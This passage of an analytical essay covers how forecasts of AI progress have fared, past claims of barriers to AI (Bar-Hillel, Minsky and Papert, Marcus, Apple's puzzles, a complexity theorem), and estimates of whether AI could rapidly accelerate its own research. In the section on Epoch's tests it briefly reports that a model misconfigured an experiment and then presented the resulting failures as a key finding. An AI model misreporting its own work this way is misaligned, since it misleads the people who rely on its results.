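But forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. So the forecasters did not consistently expect too much or too little progress. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the scored questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' better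 results on AI may be due as much to optimism about their own fields as to knowledge.

The tournament also gives Kokotajlo's distinction some support. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. But they also failed to beat one that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so these results are only mild evidence for trusting trends in AI.

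According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, the XPT participants' arguments for a late arrival of advanced AI included "unforeseen blockers", and their arguments for an early arrival included help from quantum computing or some other new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for a fairly demanding kind of advanced AI was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

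The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts and superforecasters, has also underestimated progress on the questions that have early results. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter noted that 33% meant five of the fifteen problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the improvement was smaller than it looked.

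In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's forecasts about AI's effects on society reach to 2040, so nobody can score them yet, but both experts and superforecasters raised them between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

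*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026, a year after the paper appeared, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. If the experts thought success was equally likely in each year, their answer implied about a 6% chance of success in the first year.

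People who follow AI closely did better. The survey from late 2024 had 421 respondents, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
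| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who consider technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents overestimated progress on some benchmarks, underestimated it on others, and were nearly right twice. On real-world use, they greatly underestimated how much customers would pay and overestimated how worried the public would become. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but that explains only part of the underestimate. Even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

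Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own answers in a post on Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The conventional wisdom is that people make the opposite mistakes, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical use. She felt she had done the same in earlier years, when useful products arrived later than she had imagined.

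The *AI 2027* scenario is the closest of these to a plan. Lifland (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The results for real-world use were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted.

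AI's contribution to research was further behind, mainly because the team now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. That part of the shortfall comes from a wrong starting estimate, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI has improved since.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, according to AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The worst error was again about public concern, which grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted. The forecasters were grading their own work, and the figures depend on how one averages the predictions. In February, other reasonable methods gave anything from 58% to 84%.

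At 65% of the predicted pace, developments take about 1.5 times as long as predicted, which is close to the 1.6 times that the students' theses took. The match may be a coincidence, but the pattern across the groups fits the 1994 experiments. The people who wrote out a story step by step predicted too fast a pace, and most of the people judging the field from outside predicted too slow a pace. The survey respondents, many of whom extrapolated trends, made the closest predictions on benchmarks.

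The forecasters behind the scenario moved their forecasts later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo then moved his median for AI that can replace a company's human programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the forecasters had kept running into unexpected delays, they would have had to move their forecasts later each time.

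Predictions can also fail in ways that have little to do with the speed of progress. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three of the major predictions on track, two open and two too early to judge. The only clear failure was the prediction that freely available models would become less important.

### Delays during the takeoff itself

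All these scores concern AI's progress before a takeoff. There is no comparable past trend from which to forecast the takeoff itself, so even models that start from measured trends rely on assumptions about how the process will change once people are no longer doing the work. By Kokotajlo's distinction, the planning fallacy should matter most in forecasts of the takeoff.

The forecasters at AI Futures Project have already found one such omission. Until recently their model ignored the time it takes to retrain an AI system after its algorithms improve, and including it made the takeoff somewhat slower. They also know that the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design and production, which would make the takeoff faster.

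Lifland and his colleague Brendan Halstead allow for further surprises in different ways. An earlier model of theirs gave December 2028 for superhuman programming. Lifland moved his median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and he thinks the later date now looks better. He still adds some time for possible mistakes, but less than before, because they have tested the new model more thoroughly. In the next stage, AI comes to match top experts in nearly everything. Halstead assumes a 25% chance that steps missing from the model will make this stage take at least six months.

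However, ordinary delays wouldn't prevent a rapid takeoff. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the time from fully automated programming to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. If both were as overoptimistic as the thesis students, the true figures would be about 20 months and a little over three years. Even doubling the medians gives two and four years, which would still be rapid.

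Rare, very large overruns matter more. If the takeoff ran as far over schedule as the worst 18% of technology projects ran over budget, Kokotajlo's one-year forecast would become about five and a half years, and Lifland's two-year forecast would become eleven. The comparison is rough, because costs and schedules don't overrun by the same amounts and AI research isn't much like installing an accounting system. But someone who argues from past projects that a barrier is likely needs evidence that overruns of that size are common, because the average project overruns by far less.

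## How past claims of a barrier in AI have fared

Since the 1950s, people have claimed that one goal or another was out of AI's reach, and enough time has passed to judge many of these claims. Most of the famous ones now look wrong. But some of them identified a real obstacle that took decades to overcome, and for a ten-year forecast, such an obstacle is a barrier. So how long each obstacle lasted and how people overcame it matter as much as whether they did.

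### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, came to think that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he used the example sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know at once that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work that out.

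He argued that giving the program more of the surrounding text wouldn't help, because the text doesn't include the sizes of these things, which readers already know. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge too, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

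Bar-Hillel also warned against being impressed by partial success. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English translations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 translations remain, and the job looks nearly finished. Bar-Hillel thought the rest would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few percent would never be solved. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, and described the view that the field was stuck unless it radically changed its whole approach.

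He was right about a great deal. American funding for machine translation collapsed after a critical official report in 1966, and for decades translation programs made the kind of mistake he had described. From 1984 a project called Cyc tried to write something like his encyclopedia by hand, but after millions of entries it still hadn't given computers ordinary common sense. A radically different approach finally worked. Neural networks that learn to predict words in enormous amounts of text also pick up facts about boxes and pens. By 2019 the best language models could resolve about 90% of a standard set of similarly tricky sentences.

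The obstacle was real and lasted more than half a century. Bar-Hillel's mistake was to conclude that there was no way to give a machine this knowledge because he couldn't think of one.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

A perceptron is a simple neural network. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that no amount of training can make such networks do certain tasks.

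The simplest example is the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0. With one input on, the answer must be yes, so a and b are each greater than t. But then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on. The book's theorems go much further. For instance, a perceptron whose parts each see only a small region of a picture can't tell whether a figure is in one piece.

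The 1969 theorems still hold, but they don't apply to networks with more layers. A network can solve the two-input problem with a middle unit that switches on only when both inputs are on and has a weight of −2 in the final sum. If each input has a weight of 1, the total is 0 with both off, 1 with one on and 0 with both on, so a threshold of one half gives the right answer in every case.

Minsky and Papert knew that deeper networks could compute more, but doubted that these networks would keep the perceptron's attractions, such as its simple training rule. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the perceptron to more layers was "sterile", and they invited others to confirm or reject it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how well deeper networks could be trained with backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts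 the weight accordingly. Deep networks came to dominate image recognition a quarter of a century later, when computers and datasets were big enough.

Historians disagree about how much the book itself held back research on neural networks. Many people remembered it as a proof that neural networks don't work, but its proof covered only one kind of network. Its claim about other kinds was explicitly labelled as a guess.

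### Dreyfus and the monkey

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that human skill doesn't consist of following rules. A chess master sees which few moves are worth considering without counting through thousands, and Dreyfus thought programs without this ability would get stuck. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. Thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, without ever acquiring the ability Dreyfus had in mind. Dreyfus had described how people play well and assumed that machines would have to do it the same way.

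Dreyfus was more accurate about timing than his opponents. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took nearly forty. The programs he mainly attacked, which relied on hand-written rules, never led to anything like general intelligence.

Hubert Dreyfus popularised an objection he credited to Bar-Hillel, the "first-step fallacy". This is the mistake of concluding from success at an easy version of a task that one is on a continuous path to the hard version. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

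The strength of an early success as evidence depends on how often dead ends also begin with one. Suppose 90% of the approaches that eventually reach a goal do well on the easy version, and so do 80% of the approaches that never get there. An early success then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and someone who gave the approach a 10% chance should raise it to about 11%. A long series of successes on harder and harder versions is much better evidence, because few dead ends last that long. Current AI has had such a series of successes on tasks like programming. The objection still applies to abilities outside the series. If choosing what to research is a different kind of skill from carrying out the research, steady progress at carrying it out may be weak evidence of progress at choosing it.

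### Deep learning's wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". AI companies were relying on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Marcus pointed out that these laws were observed regularities that might not last, and that predicting words better wasn't the same as understanding them. Despite the title, he suggested only that the field might already be getting diminishing returns. He also thought that reliable reasoning would require combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

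Within weeks of publication, OpenAI and Google presented models that were far better at drawing pictures from descriptions and at explaining their reasoning. ChatGPT came out in November, and GPT-4 the following March. Anyone who had read the title as a forecast for the next few years would have been badly wrong.

Some of the article's claims have held up better. Models kept inventing facts for years, and scale alone didn't fix this. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the gaps in Anthropic's newest model are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, though the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Today's systems also write and run programs and check proofs with formal software, which Marcus counts as a point in his favour. He has a case, since programs are symbolic. But neural networks learned to use those tools through more of the training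 he doubted, and AI companies didn't have to rebuild their systems around hand-made rules.

It is hard to grade the article more exactly than that, because Marcus didn't say which score would stop rising, or when.

### Running out of text

In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that AI companies would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They revised this forecast in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work about as well as books and articles, and because models can learn from the same text several times. They now estimated that the stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and that training would exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

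The date doesn't depend much on the size of the stock of text, as a rough calculation shows. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, a twentieth of the estimated total. If training sets grow 2.5-fold each year, they will reach the total in about 3.3 years. Twice as much text would add only nine months.

The forecast still looks about right for ordinary text. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may find it hard to write useful demonstrations for AI that is better than they are. But these shortages matter less now because, in mathematics and programming, models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The method should also suit AI research, where agents can test a change and quickly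 see the result. It is less clear how well it will work in fields like biology, where feedback is slow, noisy or expensive.

In late 2024, news reports said that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. They said other companies were having similar trouble with pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. That December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had championed scaling, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end" because there is only one internet to train on.

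OpenAI was already using a way around this barrier. Its o1 model, released in September 2024, had learned to reason at length from its own successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. The company's next model of this type, o3, made the jump on FrontierMath that surprised the forecasters surveyed in late 2024.

Pretraining still mattered, though. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and extra attempts hardly help with a problem that a model has almost no chance of solving, as Naam pointed out about running many agents. A better pretrained model can therefore learn from more problems. According to the launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI invested heavily in pretraining for that model, alongside reinforcement learning. The 2024 reports were probably accurate about the models companies had just trained, but they were a poor guide to the pace of AI because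 people mistook weakening returns from one method for weakening returns overall.

### Apple's puzzles

By 2025 the question was whether the reasoning models had a limit of their own. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), researchers at Apple tested models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take at least 31 moves and eight take at least 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

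Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times per model at each size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks and almost always failed with eight. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, models began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

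A rebuttal, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The rebuttal argues that the study confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out long answers, and it makes three objections. Models have limited room to write out thousands of moves. Some of the larger River Crossing puzzles have no solution, so the models were bound to fail them. And the length of a solution is a bad measure of how difficult it is to find.

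The objections are correct but don't explain the earliest failures. At ten tokens a move, the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. The crossings become impossible at six pairs, but Claude failed at three. A better explanation for much of the collapse is that small errors add up. The table shows how often a solver would finish the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if every move had the same chance of being right.

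| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time seems to fail abruptly at around eight disks, but a somewhat lower error rate would get it past that point. However, Claude's scores fell more steeply than a constant error rate predicts, and it sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten. Still, a sharp drop in a score is weak evidence of a fundamental limit, because occasional mistakes produce one too.

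Later models have made the broad conclusion hard to defend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Neither test requires a thousand correct moves in a row, so these scores don't show that the specific weakness is gone. But the weakness matters little when a model is allowed to write code, since a program of a few lines solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks.

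### Original mathematics

Many people also believed language models could never do original mathematics, because a system trained to predict text could only recombine what others had written. An event in October 2025 seemed to confirm this. An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he had marked them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding the solutions in published papers.

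Thirteen months later Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody could have looked up that proof. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers contributed much to this progress, and proof-checking software let people trust a proof too long for anyone to read. The argument that models only recombine known ideas was also incomplete from the start. Most human proofs recombine known ideas too, so the argument doesn't establish a limit unless one can say which theorems can't be proved that way.

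Toby Ord's narrower version of the doubt, that AI hasn't shown it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields, has not been refuted, even though the broader claim has.

### Long, messy work

The claim that has held up best is that AI does worse at real jobs than its test scores suggest. Epoch AI has been checking this on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that every task would have gone back for revision.

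A quick reader would miss some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

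This result supports sceptics less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements in November, up from 65% for its predecessor in October. Second, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try. If evaluators remove the tasks that AI passes, a result of "no passes" partly reflects which tasks are left. The unreliability is real and useful to know about, but it seems to be shrinking rather than fixed.

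### Why the list gives no base rate

Most of the claims above failed in whole or in part, but this doesn't show that a new claim of a barrier will probably fail too, because these cases are not a random sample. People are more likely to retell a refuted claim, which often comes with a famous name and an embarrassing quotation, than one that held up, which leaves no event to describe. Suppose experts made 100 claims and half of them failed. If people remember 80% of the failures but only 20% of the rest, they will remember 40 claims that failed and 10 that held up, and think that such claims fail 80% of the time.

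Some claims of a barrier were correct but have been forgotten. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI methods which worked on toy problems would break down on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. He was right about the methods of the time. Many optimistic predictions have also failed, from Simon and Newell's forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years to the early promises about self-driving cars.

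The wording of a claim also affects how it can be settled. Waiting can never prove "AI will never do X" right, so the claim stays undecided unless it fails. A collection of settled "never" claims will therefore contain only failures, however wise the people who made them.

Obstacles in AI used to last for decades, and now they seem to be overcome within a year or two. Part of that change is probably real, because far more people and money are at work. But an obstacle claimed in 2022 hasn't had time to last twenty years, so any recent obstacle that we can already call overcome must have been overcome quickly.

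### Questions to ask of a new claim

The cases are more useful for showing what separates a strong claim from a weak one. Five questions do most of the work:

1. **Would the argument also rule out the human brain?** This is much like the test Yudkowsky applied to Chollet's arguments. Brains can also show that an obstacle has a way round. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, roughly 100,000 times fewer than Llama 3 read, so learning well from much less text is possible, even if nobody yet knows how to make a machine do it.
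2. **Does it limit one method or all of them?** Minsky and Papert's theorems covered one kind of network, the reports of 2024 covered one stage of training, and Apple's researchers tested models that couldn't run code. In each case people got past the limit by doing something else.
3. **Does it give a quantity and a date?** Epoch AI's forecast about text did, so its authors could find their mistake and correct it. Marcus's wall had no location, which is why people still argue about whether AI has hit it.
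4. **Does it stop progress or delay it, and for how long?** The answer has to be set against the forecast in question. Bar-Hillel's obstacle was only a delay, but a delay of that length in AI research would rule out a rapid takeoff for everyone now working on it.
5. **How many people gain by finding a way round it?** A few research groups cared about training deeper networks in 1970. Today, some of the world's richest companies would profit from getting past almost any obstacle to better AI. This counts for less when a success is hard to recognise, as with much of the work in Epoch's test, because people can't easily train a model towards a goal they can't score.

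A claim can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The claim of a data shortage includes a date and a quantity, but the shortage limits only one source of training material, and many people are working to replace it. This suggests that the shortage is a real obstacle but is unlikely to be a barrier in fields where AI can check its own work.

### A theorem against human-like AI

The questions are most useful for claims that sound unanswerable, such as mathematical proofs. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

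In one thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia has unlimited access to perfect examples of what people do in different situations. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She only needs a reasonable chance of producing a program that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random choice would.

The proof compares her task with a puzzle already known to be hard. A source produces pairs, each containing a string of bits and a yes-or-no label. Either some short, fast program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The puzzle is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no efficient method can do this, assuming a conjecture about hard problems that nearly all computer scientists believe.

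Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method. We could give it pairs from the source, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, and test the program it produces on fresh pairs. If the program beats a coin flip, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it doesn't, there is none. Her method would therefore solve the hard puzzle efficiently, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a mind only superficially.

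*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof goes wrong by feeding the learning method example pairs from an arbitrary source. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour, which is full of structure. For example, people who play chess mostly obey its rules. An arbitrary source could be something like a secret code, and a method that is useless at breaking codes can still be excellent at learning how people behave. The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

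Guerzhoy adds that if "human behaviour" in the proof were replaced with "the labels on a standard collection of photographs", the same steps would show that no machine can learn to recognise those photographs. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. To repair the argument, someone would need to define human-like behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and account for some learning systems suiting some kinds of data especially well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a repair is impossible, or that he has proved human-like AI is possible.

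Someone who couldn't follow the proof could still have doubted it by considering the brain. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought may be an efficient computation, but deny that anyone can find an equivalent program in time, by any means. Yet evolution found one. Suppose the work of finding it doubled with every bit needed to describe a situation. For situations of only 300 bits, about as much as forty letters of text, the search would take around 10⁹⁰ steps, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Evolution can't have done that either. It never tried to copy a given set of behaviours and simply kept what survived, which could explain how it avoided such a search. But engineers can do the same by training an AI to succeed at tasks instead of imitating people.

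The theorem is about matching human behaviour from examples, but an AI could speed up AI research without behaving like a person.

The phrase "the next few decades" doesn't come from the mathematics. The theorem describes how the work grows as situations get more complex, but not how much work any actual situation requires. Problems that are hard in this sense can often be solved at useful sizes. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is a textbook example, and in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points.

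If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would be a permanent limit that no amount of money could overcome. The theorem looks strong because the bar it says can't be met is so low, but this also makes it easy to doubt. Suppose a person might give 100 out of 10,000 possible replies to a question. Choosing at random would succeed 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia needs to do only slightly better. Today's chatbots seem to do that easily in ordinary conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that chatbots stop resembling people under rigorous testing, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. But unless they say beforehand which test would be rigorous enough, no result could count against their claim.

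## Whether measured bottlenecks would stop AI from speeding up its own research

Companies and economists have begun to measure how far AI can speed up AI research, so this part of the dispute no longer depends only on theorems and analogies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Alan Chan and 21 co-authors published in September 2026, reviews the evidence on four frictions: discoveries get harder to make, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take a long time however good the researchers are. The co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, whose companies are trying to automate AI research, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned about where that could lead.

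They focus on a software-driven explosion, in which AI improves algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays the same. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

### Diminishing returns

As a field uses up its easy discoveries, progress takes more work. But automated research also gains workers as it succeeds, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger:

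1. Software efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.
2. The larger workforce makes discoveries 2^λ times as fast. If nobody duplicates anyone else's work, λ is 1 and the pace doubles.
3. The next doubling is harder, because the easier ideas are gone. It takes 2^β times as much research.

The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. With no loss from parallel work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use for training efficiency.

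| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 21 months | 111 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 months | 28 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 days | 20 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 7 days | 15 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. If that were enough to take AI far beyond human level, a takeoff could be rapid even with r at exactly 1, because the ten doublings would take 45 months. r would have to be above 1 for a takeoff to be rapid if it required thirty doublings. Nobody knows how many it would take, so we can't tell from r alone whether diminishing returns are a barrier.

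The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which used the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and values above 1 would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these extend below 1, so the data in those fields also fit a process that fades.

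The data are weak too. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. Suppose efficiency doubled ten times while the number of authors doubled seven times, which gives an r of about 1.4. If many useful ideas came from people in neighbouring fields, and the true workforce doubled twelve times, r would be only about 0.8.

Chips also became far more plentiful during the years the estimates cover, and some of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms may have depended on this. The transformer, for example, helps much more when a company has huge amounts of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than the estimates. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and because one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number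 of mediocre ones.

Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates and find that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. They use a λ of 1.4, meaning that doubling the number of researchers speeds up discovery 2.6 times. This value is strange because they also list duplicated work among the frictions, and duplicated work would lower λ. With the same r and a λ of 1, meaning no gain or loss from parallel work, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, because researchers often get in each other's way, it takes more than three and a half years.

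The calculation is also cautious because it starts at today's pace, even though Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than current systems. They conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but add that the finding relies on limited data and simplified models.

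### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The calculation also leaves out experiments. A million automated researchers may have plenty of ideas, but they need chips to test them, and the supply of chips doesn't grow in a software-driven explosion.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of computing power halves relative to researchers' wages, a company that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Researchers might, for example, choose their experiments better or learn the same thing from smaller ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and even unlimited thinking can speed up research only up to a limit.

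Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two models produced opposite results. σ was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power as the input, but −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

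Both answers come from the same history. Computing power got much cheaper compared with wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. If computing power and researchers were complements, the companies should have spent relatively more on researchers, who had become the scarce input. So the first model implies that the two are substitutes. But AI models grew so fast that the cost of an experiment near full size rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments instead of replacing them with researchers, so the second model implies that the two are complements.

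Even when Whitfill and Wu allow for guesswork in their data, each estimate is more than two standard errors away from 1. More data of the same kind would therefore help less than knowing which model is right. They point out that if the first model were correct, adding the size of the training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it did. For the second model, they had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. By another estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

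Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They conclude from this study that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Better algorithms alone don't remove the problem. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 20 experiments a year at close to full size. An algorithm that gets twice as much out of each chip improves the experiments and the frontier model equally, so the company can still run only 20 experiments of the relevant size.

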